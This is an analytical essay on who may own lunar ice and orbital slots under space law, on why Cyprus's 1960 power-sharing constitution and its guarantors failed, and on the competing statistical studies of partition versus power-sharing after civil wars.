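Opponents call this appropriation under another name. Russia's delegation told the UN's space-law subcommittee in May 2025 that the law should treat resources as an inseparable part of outer space (*Выступление делегации Российской Федерации по пункту 8*). On this view, nobody can come to own ice by removing it from a crater that nobody can own. Scientific samples are different because Article I separately protects research. Article II's ban on "national" appropriation also covers companies, because their title to the ice would come from a national law and their government is responsible for them under Article VI.

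The comparison with fishing at sea helps the miners less than it first appears to. Ice in a crater does not replenish itself as fish do, so it is more like the minerals on the deep seabed, which have a separate rule in maritime law. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea calls them the common heritage of mankind and puts the International Seabed Authority in charge of licences. But governments negotiated that rule, and the Outer Space Treaty contains nothing similar. The treaty's wording seems to allow a crew to take some ice, though it gives much weaker support to taking all of it.

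Governments tried to write the missing rule in the 1970s. The American space lawyer Dula records that the Soviet Union asked the UN General Assembly for a treaty on the Moon in May 1971. The Moon Agreement, annexed to the Assembly's *Resolution Adopted by the General Assembly* (1979), makes the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind. Its parties promise to set up an international regime for mining when it is about to become feasible. Until then, "natural resources in place" belong to nobody, which arguably lets a miner own them once they have left the ground.

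*The Moon Agreement Forty Years Later* (Mayer, 2022) reports that the agreement did not enter into force until July 1984 and that no state that launches its own astronauts has ratified it. LegaCarta's *Agreement governing the Activities of States on the Moon* attributes the American and Russian refusal mainly to the words "common heritage". Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) think most of the criticism is unjustified, and argue that agreed rules would attract the investment that mining needs. But few states have been persuaded. The Dutch government's *Agreement governing the activities of States on the moon* shows that Saudi Arabia gave notice of its withdrawal in January 2023. Its departure a year later left 17 parties.

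In November 2015 the United States passed a law giving its citizens ownership of any space resource they recover, but said it was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Volynskaya (2016), a lawyer at the Russian space agency, replied that mining concerned the whole space community and should not be a priority only for individual states. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan passed their own laws in 2017, 2019 and 2021.

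NASA then tried to create a precedent. In 2020 it offered companies small sums, in one case a dollar, to collect lunar soil and transfer ownership to NASA on the Moon. NASA had little use for the soil, but lawyers interpret treaties partly by how the parties behave, so each unopposed sale strengthens the American interpretation. The Outer Space Treaty has no clause like Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty to deprive such acts of legal effect, so governments on both sides have reason to act early and protest loudly.

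Also in 2020, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles named after NASA's programme to return people to the Moon. The Accords affirm that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also provide for safety zones, areas around a base or mine where other operators should give notice and coordinate before entering. A zone should be no larger than the hazard requires and should end when the operation does. Payload's *The Artemis Accords by the Numbers* describes the principles as non-binding, and *Artemis Accords Reach Another Milestone with Portugal* explains that a country can sign without joining the Artemis programme.

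| Text | Who may own the land | Who may own what comes out of it | Who has accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No state | No express rule | 118 parties |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | Nobody | Left to a future international regime | 17 parties |
| American law, 2015 | The United States claims none | The American who recovers it | The United States |
| Artemis Accords, 2020 | As in the 1967 treaty | Extraction is not inherently appropriation | 78 signatories, without legal force |

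### A safety zone around a crater

Suppose an American company builds a base on the rim of a crater one kilometre wide. The crater holds 10,000 tonnes of ice, the only deposit within reach. Rockets landing there throw up dust, which can damage machinery a long way off because the Moon has no air to slow it. The company therefore declares a safety zone reaching two kilometres from the crater's centre. The zone covers about 12.6 square kilometres, or one three-millionth of the Moon's surface, but it contains all of the ice within reach.

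A year later, a Chinese rover arrives to drill. China has not signed the Accords, and Article I of the Outer Space Treaty gives it free access to the crater. But Article IX requires due regard for work already under way, and the rover's drilling might interfere with the company's. Whoever arrives first can therefore use the duty of due regard to keep others out. At 500 tonnes a year, the company would use up the ice in 20 years and then end the zone, as it should under the Accords. Rivals can take turns on a throne because it remains after each turn, but here the next user would find no ice left.

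The distinction between sovereignty, possession and use helps in deciding when this exclusion becomes ownership. The United States could truthfully say that it claims no sovereignty over the crater. If the company only asks for notice and suggests a safe route, it has little more than a right of use. If visitors need its permission, it has possession. If it refuses a rover that could drill on the far side of the crater without endangering anyone, it is protecting its supply of ice rather than its safety. It is sensible to treat that refusal as the start of ownership, because the company then has everything of value that an owner would have.

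Outsiders would struggle to tell which kind of refusal they had met, since the company knows its own hazards best. This is Fearon's problem of hidden information, and the treaty partly remedies it. Article XII opens all stations and equipment on the Moon to representatives of the other parties, provided they give reasonable notice and their own side allows the same access in return. An inspector could check whether a two-kilometre zone was necessary or whether a bank of soil beside the landing pad would allow a much smaller one.

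The zone also affects what states do before anyone lands. Suppose the ice is worth 100, and rushing to get there early adds 30 to a state's costs. Two states that arrive together split the ice evenly, so each gets 50 if neither rushes. If only one rushes and can keep 90% of the ice, it ends up with 60 and the other gets 10. Each is better off rushing whatever the other does, so both rush, split the ice and end up with 20 each. If a rule limited the first arrival to 70% of the ice, rushing alone would yield only 40, and both would do better to wait. A cap on the share one operator may take would therefore do more to discourage rushing than a promise that its zone is temporary.

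### The orbit that Colombia still claims

A satellite about 35,800 kilometres above the equator circles the earth once a day, so it seems to hang over one spot. This geostationary orbit is useful for communications, but it has room for only so many satellites before their signals interfere. In December 1976 Colombia, Ecuador, Indonesia, Kenya and several other equatorial countries met in Bogotá and claimed the segments above them. They argued that the orbit exists because of the earth's gravity, which makes it a natural resource of the countries below. They also argued that Article II did not apply, because no treaty defines where outer space begins.

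The physics was poor, since Earth's gravity comes from its whole mass and holds the Moon in orbit too. Their complaint about fairness was much better, because rich countries were taking the best positions on a first-come, first-served basis, and states without satellites feared that none would be left.

No equatorial government could reach the orbit to remove a satellite, and operators kept launching without asking permission. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies and orbital positions, addressed part of the complaint in 1988. Its members adopted a plan that reserved at least one position for every country for certain satellite services. This gave the equatorial states some of the use they wanted without any territory, much as equal access to Svalbard satisfied American mining companies.

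Most of the claimants gradually stopped pressing for sovereignty. Kenya joined the treaty in 1984 and Indonesia ratified it in 2002, and a list kept by the UK government shows no reservations by either. Colombia ratified only in March 2024, and declared that "the segment of the geostationary orbit corresponding to Colombia is part of Colombia". France, Germany and Britain objected in early 2025 that this declaration was incompatible with the treaty's purpose and had no legal effect. Colombia's constitution includes the claim, so a government might find it easier to repeat the claim than to amend the constitution.

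Under the ITU's rules, a state can also hold an exclusive position without owning it. An operator that registers a position gets protection from interference, but loses its priority if it does not put a satellite there within seven years. A similar rule on the Moon would stop a company from reserving a crater with idle equipment. It would not solve the problem of the ice running out, because mining depletes the ice, whereas an orbital position can be reused after a satellite leaves.

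### Two lunar programmes in late 2026

Support for the Accords grew quickly in 2026. The American delegate told the UN subcommittee in April that 61 countries had signed (United Nations, *Outer Space*, meeting transcript). There were 76 signatories by late September (Dooren, 2026, *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories*), and Vietnam became the 78th on 28 October (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Vietnam as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). At the Accords' fifth anniversary, a senior NASA official called them "a bulwark against chaos" (The Space Review). However, the number of signatures is a poor measure of how the Accords would work in a dispute, since few signatories can reach the Moon and neither China nor Russia has signed.

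China and Russia are planning a lunar research station of their own. In late 2024 it had 13 partner countries, none of which had signed the Accords, according to the American Institute of Physics. Two of them, Thailand and Senegal, have since signed, and China's lunar probes have carried instruments from France, Italy, Sweden and Switzerland, so the two groups are not closed blocs.

China's legal position is less hostile to mining than Russia's. In its 2024 submission, China said that the ban on appropriation applies to resources, but asked the UN to work out what that means in practice and to prevent operators from exhausting a deposit. It also listed plans for one probe to look for ice in shadowed ground near the Moon's south pole in about 2026, and for another to test the use of lunar resources in about 2028. These plans give China good reason to avoid a rule against all extraction.

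The UN subcommittee has a working group on space resources, which Freeland chairs. The group plans to finish a set of recommended principles in 2027, which the General Assembly might then adopt (UNOOSA, *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*). *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025) repeats the ban on appropriation and the right of free access. A separate part, for provisions on which there is no common understanding, contains the statement that extraction is not inherently appropriation and the permission to declare temporary safety zones. The extraction clause was still in dispute in October 2025, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

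In April 2026 the group agreed to produce a consolidated draft by early September and hold up to six more meetings, starting on 24 September, according to a United Nations transcript. The delegations disagree widely. The United States told the subcommittee that existing law works and new binding agreements are unnecessary. Russia has suggested considering an international body modelled on the ITU or the Seabed Authority, and Greece has offered both as models, along with the Antarctic regime. Vylegzhanin, Yuzbashyan and Suvorov (2025), three Russian jurists, hold that space law has rules for all activities but no special regime for the resources of celestial bodies. Because the principles will only be recommendations, the most likely agreement is one that repeats Article II and lets each side keep its own interpretation.

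In August 2025 NASA's acting head, Sean Duffy, ordered faster work on a nuclear reactor for the Moon and warned that the first country to put one there could declare a "keep-out zone" that would hamper the United States. Critics of the Accords raise a similar objection to American zones. The risk also gives Washington a reason to want strict limits on the size of such zones, especially if it expects China to arrive first. On 1 April 2026 NASA launched four astronauts on a ten-day flight around the Moon, its first crewed flight there since the Apollo programme, and it plans a permanent presence on the surface.

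Nobody has yet mined the Moon for profit, so the treaty's long record of compliance is little evidence about mining, as is the unbroken ban in Antarctica. The serious test would come if both programmes wanted the same shadowed crater or the same sunlit ridge beside it, and one got there first. The treaty would be working well if the first operator moved its landing pad or admitted an inspector so that its rival could drill, and badly if the operator demanded that its rival seek permission and nobody could make it explain why. A state that found the treaty too restrictive could also leave on one year's notice, but it would have less reason to if the permissive reading had already let it take the ice.

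## Can guarantors hold a power-sharing state together? Cyprus after 1960

A guarantor is an outside power that promises to uphold a settlement and to intervene if necessary. The Antarctic and space treaties have none, but Cyprus had three when it became independent from Britain in August 1960: Greece, Turkey and Britain. Its power-sharing constitution reserved offices, seats and vetoes for each of the island's two main communities, the Greek Cypriots (about 78% of the 573,000 inhabitants) and the Turkish Cypriots (about 18%). The joint government broke down after three years. In 1974 officers from Greece overthrew the president, Turkey invaded, and a military line has divided the island ever since.

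### An agreement made in Zurich

Most Greek Cypriots wanted *enosis*, union with Greece, and in 1955 the armed group EOKA began to fight the British for it. Turkish Cypriots did not want to become a small minority in Greece, and their leaders called for *taksim*, the partition of the island. By 1958 people from the two communities were killing each other. Greece and Turkey, both members of NATO, wanted to end the quarrel. In February 1959 their prime ministers, Konstantinos Karamanlis and Adnan Menderes, met in Zurich and agreed to rule out both union and partition.

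Neither the Cypriots nor Britain took part in the Zurich talks. A week later, at a conference in London, the three governments put the terms to the Greek Cypriot leader, Archbishop Makarios, and the Turkish Cypriot leader, Fazıl Küçük. Makarios objected, then accepted. According to the Cyprus Mail opinion column *How Cyprus paid the price of vague wording*, the clause on intervention troubled him most.

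Cypriots had more say in the detailed text. A commission with delegations from Greece, Turkey and both communities wrote it over the following year. Glafkos Clerides led the Greek Cypriot delegation and Rauf Denktash led the Turkish Cypriot one. But the *Constitution of the Republic of Cyprus* made the articles taken from Zurich "basic", which meant that nobody could ever amend them. Cypriots never voted on the constitution. It also did not treat smaller groups, such as the Armenians and Maronites, as separate communities, and they had three months to choose which of the two communities to join.

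### Seven to three

The president was always a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president always a Turkish Cypriot, and each community elected its own. The constitution also fixed most other shares of power.

| | Greek Cypriots | Turkish Cypriots |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 78% | 18% |
| Ministers | 7 | 3 |
| Seats in the House of Representatives | 35 | 15 |
| Civil service and police | 70% | 30% |
| Army of 2,000 | 60% | 40% |

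Seats in proportion to population would have split 40 to 10, according to Country Studies' *1960 Constitution*.

The president and the vice-president could each veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security, but could only send other decisions back for reconsideration. Neither could stop Cyprus from joining an organisation to which both Greece and Turkey belonged. *Opinion of Professor M.H. Mendelson O.C. on the Application* quotes this exception from the outline that preceded the constitution. This exception seems to protect Greece and Turkey more than either community in Cyprus.

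Most laws needed only a simple majority in the House, but laws on taxes, elections and municipalities needed a majority among each community's members. If all 50 members voted, eight Turkish Cypriots could defeat a tax bill that the other 42 supported. The constitution also required separate Greek and Turkish municipalities in the five largest towns.

A constitutional court was supposed to settle disputes. It had one Greek Cypriot judge, one Turkish Cypriot judge and a neutral president, who could not be a citizen of Cyprus, Greece, Turkey or Britain.

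### From tax bills to shooting

The quarrel over taxes began almost at once, because the constitution let the colonial tax laws run only until 31 December 1960. The House extended them briefly, but in 1961 Turkish Cypriot members began to withhold their votes. According to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Constitution*, they were protesting the government's failure to implement the constitution. One of their complaints was that Turkish Cypriots had not received 30% of civil service posts. Greek Cypriots replied that there were too few qualified candidates and that the quota was unfair to the majority.

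The expiry date made this refusal much more powerful. Suppose the old tax law raises 100 and a new one would raise 105. If the old law stays in force until both sides agree on the new one, a refusal costs the government 5, so the minority can demand concessions worth up to 5. If the old law lapses, a refusal costs the government all 105. Moresnet's rulers had avoided this by keeping the old law until both agreed to change it. In Cyprus, Makarios told officials to keep collecting taxes under the expired laws, which gave Turkish Cypriots another breach to complain about.

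The army never came into being. The government wanted soldiers from both communities to serve in the same units, while Küçük wanted separate ones, and in October 1961 he vetoed the government's plan. Makarios then decided to have no army. Both communities built up secret forces instead.

The law on municipalities expired at the end of 1962. The government tried to put the towns under boards it appointed, and the Turkish Cypriots' communal chamber passed its own law to keep their municipalities going. In April 1963 the constitutional court struck down both measures. Its president, the German jurist Ernst Forsthoff, sided with the Turkish Cypriot judge in one case and the Greek Cypriot judge in the other. This was the neutral judge's role under the constitution, but neither side gave way and the court could not compel them. Forsthoff resigned soon afterwards, and the court stopped working.

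On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments. They would have abolished the vetoes and the separate majorities, merged the municipalities and the courts, and cut the Turkish Cypriots' share of posts to match their share of the population. In return, the vice-president would stand in for the president during his absences. Several of these changes affected the basic articles, which could not lawfully be amended even if Küçük agreed. The British high commissioner had encouraged Makarios, while the Greek foreign minister had warned him months earlier not to try to undo the agreements. Turkey rejected the proposals in mid-December, before Küçük had replied.

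Early on 21 December, Greek Cypriot police stopped some Turkish Cypriots in Nicosia to check their papers. A crowd gathered, and shots killed two Turkish Cypriots. Fighting spread across the island, and by the end of 1964 about 360 Turkish Cypriots and 170 Greek Cypriots were dead. Some 25,000 Turkish Cypriots, about a quarter of the community, fled to armed enclaves. Turkish Cypriot ministers and members of the House stopped taking part in the government, and the Greek Cypriots ran it without them.

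### What the guarantors promised and did

In the *Treaty of Guarantee* (1960), Cyprus promised not to unite with any other state and prohibited activity that promoted union or partition. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed its independence and the basic articles of its constitution. If anyone broke the treaty, Article IV required the three to consult one another. If they could not act together, each could "take action with the sole aim of re-establishing the state of affairs" that the treaty had created.

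Article IV does not specify whether "action" includes force. Turkey says it does, since a guarantor needs no special right to send a protest. Greek Cypriots answer that the United Nations Charter restricts the use of force and overrides other treaties. The treaty also names no judge to decide whether a guarantor's aim really is restoration, and sets no deadline for the guarantor's troops to leave.

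Greece and Turkey also had soldiers on the island from the start. Under the *Treaty of Alliance* (1960), which they signed with Cyprus on the same day, Greece could keep 950 there and Turkey 650. Britain kept two military bases under its own sovereignty.

| | Greece | Turkey | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | Secretly sent thousands more troops | Threatened to invade; bombed Greek Cypriot positions in August 1964 | Policed a truce line until UN peacekeepers took over |
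| 1967 | Withdrew most of the extra troops under pressure | Threatened to invade after Greek Cypriot forces attacked two villages | Left most of the mediation to the United States |
| 1974 | Its officers overthrew Makarios | Invaded and kept the north | Declined to intervene |

On 15 July 1974 the Greek military government used the officers it had supplied to the Cypriot National Guard to overthrow Makarios. The officers replaced him with Nikos Sampson, a former EOKA gunman who favoured union. Turkey's prime minister, Bülent Ecevit, flew to London and asked Britain to act jointly with Turkey. Britain refused, and Turkish troops landed on 20 July. Three days later the Greek military government collapsed and Sampson resigned. Clerides, the head of the House, became acting president, as the constitution prescribed.

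Turkey had a serious legal argument up to that point, because Greece had plainly broken the treaty and Britain would not help to enforce it. The argument is much weaker for the second offensive, which Turkey launched on 14 August, after Sampson had gone. Turkey ended it in control of more than a third of the island. At least 160,000 Greek Cypriots fled south, and most Turkish Cypriots in the south later moved north. None of this re-established the state of affairs of 1960. In 1983 Turkish Cypriot leaders declared a separate republic, which only Turkey recognises.

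### Two accounts of the same failure

In the usual Greek Cypriot account, outsiders imposed a constitution that let the Turkish Cypriots, less than a fifth of the population, paralyse the state. Makarios tried to make it workable, but the Turkish Cypriots walked out of the government because their leaders, backed by Turkey, had wanted partition all along. In this account, Turkey then used the 1974 coup as a pretext to impose partition.

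In the usual Turkish Cypriot account, the Greek Cypriots never accepted a partnership and treated independence as a step towards union. They withheld the posts promised to the Turkish Cypriots, attacked them and then kept the state for themselves, and Turkey's army saved the Turkish Cypriots in 1974. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief to host Cypriot leaders in New York* gives this account. It calls the overthrow of Makarios, the Greek Cypriots' elected president, a "Greek Cypriot coup", whereas Xinhua's *UN chief announces plans for new enlarged meeting on Cyprus issue* (2026) attributes it to Greek army officers.

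Documents support both accounts. The Akritas plan, a secret Greek Cypriot paper from 1963, proposed removing the treaty's restrictions step by step and crushing any armed resistance quickly. Turkish Cypriot papers from the same year discussed setting up a separate administration if the constitution failed. Each side was preparing for the other to break the agreement, which made the agreement harder to keep.

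### The 2004 plan

In 2004 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, put a plan for a federation to both communities. Two states, one Greek Cypriot and one Turkish Cypriot, would share a federal government led by a council of six voting members, at least two from each state. The council's presidency would rotate every 20 months, starting with a Greek Cypriot. Over a five-year term, Greek Cypriots would therefore hold it for 40 months and Turkish Cypriots for 20.

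The design fixed some of the faults of 1960. No single person had a veto, although a council decision needed at least one vote from each state. If the council deadlocked on an essential matter, a court with three Greek Cypriot, three Turkish Cypriot and three foreign judges could decide for the time being. The president was one of six council members, so the office was fairly weak, like Malaysia's rotating throne.

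On 24 April about 65% of Turkish Cypriot voters accepted the plan and 76% of Greek Cypriot voters rejected it. Denktash and Tassos Papadopoulos, by then the Greek Cypriot president, had both helped to draft the 1960 constitution, and both campaigned against the plan.

The result is weak evidence of whether Greek Cypriots would accept rotation, because polls suggested that security worried them more. The plan kept the Treaty of Guarantee and let Turkish soldiers leave in stages over many years, while the Greek Cypriots would give up their internationally recognised government at once. Go-Kameyama faced a similar problem when he handed over Japan's imperial regalia in exchange for a promise about the next succession. Greek Cypriots also had little to lose by rejecting the plan, because Cyprus would join the European Union a week later regardless, whereas Turkish Cypriots were relying on the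 plan to bring them in.

### The talks of 2025–26

Another round of talks collapsed in Switzerland in 2017, largely over the guarantees and Turkish troops. The parties agreed on some confidence-building measures in Geneva in March 2025. That October, Turkish Cypriots elected Tufan Erhürman, who favours a federation, by a wide margin over an incumbent who wanted two separate states.

Rotation is now a main point of dispute. Erhürman's undersecretary called it an "indispensable component of political equality" in Cyprus Mail's *Rotating presidency ‘an indispensable component of political equality’* (2026). The Greek Cypriot president, Nikos Christodoulides, objects to making rotation a precondition for talks, according to Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides accuses Erhurman of ‘setting preconditions’ on resumption of talks* (2026). Each position has some logic. Without a veto or a turn in the presidency,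 Turkish Cypriots could lose every important vote. A Greek Cypriot leader who concedes rotation before talks start has less to offer in exchange for the removal of Turkish troops.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wants full negotiations to resume before his term ends on 31 December, according to Cyprus Mail's *Guterres aims for resumption of Cyprus negotiations ‘before end of term’* (2026). On 9 November the two leaders agreed to open two new crossing points, and they are due to meet Guterres in New York on 10 December. The Cypriot news site SigmaLive reports that the Greek Cypriot side hopes this will lead to a larger meeting that restarts the talks from where they stopped in 2017. Greece, Turkey and Britain would attend it as guarantors.

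### Vetoes, guarantors or other goals?

Rigid vetoes explain the deadlock of 1961–63 better than they explain the killing. Küçük's veto blocked the formation of the army, and the requirement for separate majorities blocked the tax laws. But Colombia's two parties could also block each other's laws, yet they governed together for 16 years. In Cyprus, the vetoes stopped operating when the Turkish Cypriots left the government, but there was more fighting in 1964 and 1967. In talks that began in 1968, Denktash was ready to give up much of the veto power in return for local self-government. This suggests that Turkish Cypriots valued the vetoes mainly as protection and might have accepted another form of it.

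The guarantors' own interests best explain what happened in 1974. Suppose a guarantor values restoring the constitution at 20 and not having to send an army at 40. If it has no other interest, it will stay at home, much as Britain did. If it also values holding part of the island at 70, it will send its army, but it will then have little reason to give up that territory to restore the constitution. The guarantor most likely to intervene is therefore the one least likely to stop at restoration. South Africa's deployment in Burundi is a more hopeful precedent, since South Africa was willing to send soldiers and wanted none of Burundi's territory.

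This explanation fits 1963 less well, because Greece had advised Makarios against reopening the agreements. The guarantee may still have made both communities less willing to compromise, since Turkish Cypriots could expect Turkey's help if the government collapsed. The guarantee also had some success, since fear of a Turkish invasion is probably the main reason Greece never annexed Cyprus.

The partnership failed so quickly mainly because the two communities had other goals. Greek Cypriot leaders could have lived with an unfair quota if they had wanted the republic to last, and Turkish Cypriot members of the House could have passed a tax law if they had trusted their partners. The Greek Cypriot members were still voting for union with Greece in 1967. But these goals changed. In 1968 Makarios told voters that union was no longer feasible and won re-election with about 95% of the Greek Cypriot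 vote. Six years later, Greek officers and a violent minority of Greek Cypriots staged the coup against Makarios, who had settled for independence.

The line dividing the island has been mostly quiet since 1974. Supporters of partition cite this as evidence for their view, though a single case is not enough to establish whether separation generally works better. Greek Cypriots who lost their homes in the north still claim them, and tens of thousands of Turkish soldiers remain there. A new agreement could fairly easily reuse the rules on rotation and deadlock proposed in 2004, but finding a guarantor that both communities trust to intervene when needed and leave afterwards would be harder.

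## Is it better to separate than to share? Partition against power-sharing

After a civil war, rivals can share power in one state, as Cypriots tried to do in 1960, or accept partition, with a border dividing the territory between them. Political scientists have compared how well the two keep the peace and reached opposite conclusions, even though they studied mostly the same wars.

### Why separate?

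The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann makes the best-known case for separation in *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars* (1996). He argues that massacres and propaganda harden ethnic identities until few people will trust a leader from the other side. If the groups live in mixed towns and the state is too weak to protect them, each group arms for its own safety. This creates what scholars call a security dilemma, because neither group can tell whether the other is preparing to defend itself or to attack.

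Suppose that peace is worth 100 to a community, attacking first is worth 60, and being attacked first is worth nothing. The community does better to attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40%. If the two groups move behind a defensible line, attacking first may be worth only 20, and the community will wait unless it thinks the chance is above 80%. Fear is then less likely to start a war, even though the groups trust each other no more than before.

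Kaufmann therefore wants outside powers to protect people while they move and to stop trying to rebuild mixed states. He thinks a border does little good if it leaves the same minorities exposed on each side, whereas separate enclaves can reduce the killing even without becoming states. In *When All Else Fails* (1998), he reserves this remedy for the most extreme cases, in which mass violence is almost certain anyway.

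This is Powell's commitment problem applied to towns and villages, since a minority has no reason to disarm if the majority can later break its promises. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl (2009), in *What's in a Line?*, reply that the same problem arises after every civil war. Kaufmann treats ethnic wars as special because people can easily recognise an enemy's ethnicity. But Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out that in most civil wars, killers choose victims using local knowledge of people's loyalties. In the Greek civil war, villagers knew one another's politics so well that nobody could safely change sides. If many non-ethnic wars have still ended without partition, ethnic wars may be able to as well.

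### Why share?

The classic case for power-sharing comes from the political scientist Arend Lijphart, who studied how the Netherlands, Belgium, Austria and Switzerland had stayed stable despite deep religious or linguistic divisions. In *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), he recommended a coalition of all the main groups, a veto for each on vital matters, proportional shares of seats and public jobs, and self-government for each group in areas such as schooling. These protections limit how much a group loses if it is defeated in an election.

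Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie tested the idea on countries that, unlike Lijphart's European examples, had just fought civil wars. They studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and recorded whether each settlement shared power over the central government, the army, territory and the economy. Peace tended to last longer when a settlement covered more of these areas. Their explanation also relies on the commitment problem. A group that keeps some of the soldiers and revenue can protect itself if its partners break their promises in the cabinet.

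Another political scientist, Donald Horowitz, objects that reserved shares harden the division they are meant to manage. If a community's seats are guaranteed, its politicians compete only with one another, and the easiest way to win is to accuse a rival of giving too much away. Horowitz prefers election rules that make candidates seek votes from other communities. He is also skeptical of partition. *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* (Sambanis 2000) quotes him as writing that ethnically "homogeneous or harmonious states" are the one thing partition is unlikely to produce.

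Northern Ireland provides evidence for both sides of this argument. About 3,500 people died in the conflict between unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, the two sides share the government through a first minister and a deputy first minister with equal powers, and if either resigns, the other loses office too. The war ended, though small groups have carried out attacks since. But for about ten of the agreement's first 24 years, the province had no fully working government, mostly because one of the main parties walked out or refused to take part. The province could manage without one partly because civil servants and the British parliament could keep basic services going.

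Bosnia's central institutions are even easier to block. The Dayton agreement, which ended a war that had killed about 100,000 people, created a presidency with one Bosniak, one Croat and one Serb, who take turns as chair every eight months. Each group can also veto laws that it says threaten its vital interests. War has not returned, but the parties took more than a year to form a national government after the elections of 2010 and 2018. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the constitution discriminates against Jews, Roma and others who belong to none of the three groups, because they cannot run for the presidency. The ruling fits Horowitz's objection, since Bosnians who don't want to identify politically as Bosniak, Croat or Serb can't run either.

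### What separation cost in India

When Britain left India in 1947, it divided the country into Pakistan, with a Muslim majority, and India, with a Hindu one. The border cut through Punjab and Bengal, where the communities were thoroughly mixed, and the government published it two days after independence. About 15 million people fled across it. Estimates of the death toll range from about 200,000 to two million.

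Kaufmann could reply that this was the kind of unprotected flight he wants to prevent. The military force that was supposed to keep order in Punjab lasted only about a month. Sharing power might not have been peaceful either. In 1946 Britain proposed a loose federation. The main Hindu-led and Muslim parties at first accepted it, but they disagreed about what it meant, and the plan collapsed amid riots.

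The partition also caused new conflicts. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl trace later revolts in India's north-east partly to refugees who crossed the new border and outnumbered or displaced local people. India and Pakistan have fought several wars, mostly over Kashmir. Yet Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, count India as a success because they ask whether violence between the same parties resumed within two years of a war's end. The massacres of 1947 were part of the war being ended, and the next war with Pakistan came in 1965.

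### Four counts

Sambanis began the statistical argument by testing Kaufmann's claims on every civil war since 1944. Chapman and Roeder reworked his data and found strong support for partition. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl then reworked theirs and built a new list.

| Study | Wars | Partitions | What the authors measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sambanis | 125 civil wars | 21, recognised or not | New war within two years | 24% after partition, 26% after other outcomes |
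| Hartzell and Hoddie | 38 negotiated settlements | Not compared | How long peace lasted | Longer with more kinds of power-sharing |
| Chapman and Roeder | 72 wars they class as nationalist | 7, all recognised states | Renewed violence within two years | 14% after partition, 50% to 67% after other outcomes |
| Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl | 145 civil wars | 12 clear cases, up to 22 in all | New war within two years | No significant effect of partition |

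Chapman and Roeder distinguish three outcomes that others often combine. In a full partition, both sides become recognised states. In a de facto separation, rebels run their own territory but few governments recognise them. Under autonomy, a region governs itself inside the old state. Violence resumed after 14% of the full partitions, 50% of the de facto separations and 67% of the autonomy deals, compared with 63% of the wars that ended with a single government for everyone.

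They think autonomy does worst because it gives regional leaders schools, officials and money they can use to build a rival nation, while the central government still claims the right to overrule them. Two separate states have much less to decide together. Their argument directly challenges power-sharing, because regional self-government is one of Lijphart's four protections.

### How one country changes the result

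Seven partitions, of which only Palestine's failed, are very little evidence, and the result depends heavily on how scholars classify Croatia. Croatia declared independence from Yugoslavia in June 1991 and fought the Yugoslav army. Germany recognised it that December, and Croatia and the army agreed a ceasefire in January 1992. Serbs in the Krajina region then fought to break away from Croatia, until the Croatian army retook most of their territory in 1995.

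Chapman and Roeder class the first war as ending in a de facto separation, which failed, and the second as ending in a partition, which held. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl date the partition to the first war, when Croatia won its independence, and count it as a failure because another war followed. They do not count the 1995 outcome as a partition, because the Krajina Serbs lost.

| | As Chapman and Roeder code it | After the correction |
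|---|---|---|
| Full partitions that failed | 1 of 7 (14%) | 2 of 7 (29%) |
| De facto separations that failed | 5 of 10 (50%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |

The difference between the two outcomes shrinks from 36 percentage points to about 15. If partition made no difference, and each of the seven had the same 63% chance of renewed violence as a country under a single government, one failure or fewer would happen by chance about once in 80 tries. Two or fewer would happen about once in 14, so two failures are much weaker evidence that partition helps. In the full statistical model, which also accounts for factors such as the length of the war, the correction cuts the estimated effect of partition by 44% and leaves it barely significant.

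The case for the correction is stronger for 1995 than for 1992. The second war is hard to call a partition, because Croatia recovered most of the land. But Serb forces still held a large part of Croatia after the 1992 ceasefire, so "de facto separation" is a fair description. Keeping that label and dropping only the 1995 partition would leave one failure in six, or 17%, and Chapman and Roeder's result would look almost as good as before.

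Bosnia is another awkward case because advocates of both partition and power-sharing can cite its peace as evidence. Chapman and Roeder count it as a successful partition because it left Yugoslavia, but the war of 1992–95 was largely about whether Bosnia itself would break up, and it ended with the country whole and its groups sharing power.

### Why the studies disagree

The estimated effect of partition depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Chapman and Roeder include violence well short of war. When Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl ran the same model on new wars alone, the effect fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. They argue that this also undermines the theory, since partition is supposed to stop disputes from escalating.

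The critics also dispute which wars belong in the comparison. Chapman and Roeder's theory is about groups that want their own state, but by the critics' count only 39 of the 72 wars fit that description. The others include a religious uprising in Nigeria in 1980. Among the 39, the benefit of partition was again not significant, although with so few wars even a real benefit might not show up. When the critics looked only at new wars within this group, autonomy did best, with no failures. Autonomy, which Chapman and Roeder rank last, therefore comes first under another reasonable choice of wars and outcomes.

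A deeper difficulty is that partition tends to follow deadlier wars. In Chapman and Roeder's figures, a typical war that ended in partition had killed about ten times as many people as a typical war that ended with a single government. Partition may look worse than it is because it was tried in harder cases. But peacekeepers were present after 71% of the partitions and only 33% of the settlements under a single government, which could make partition look better than it is.

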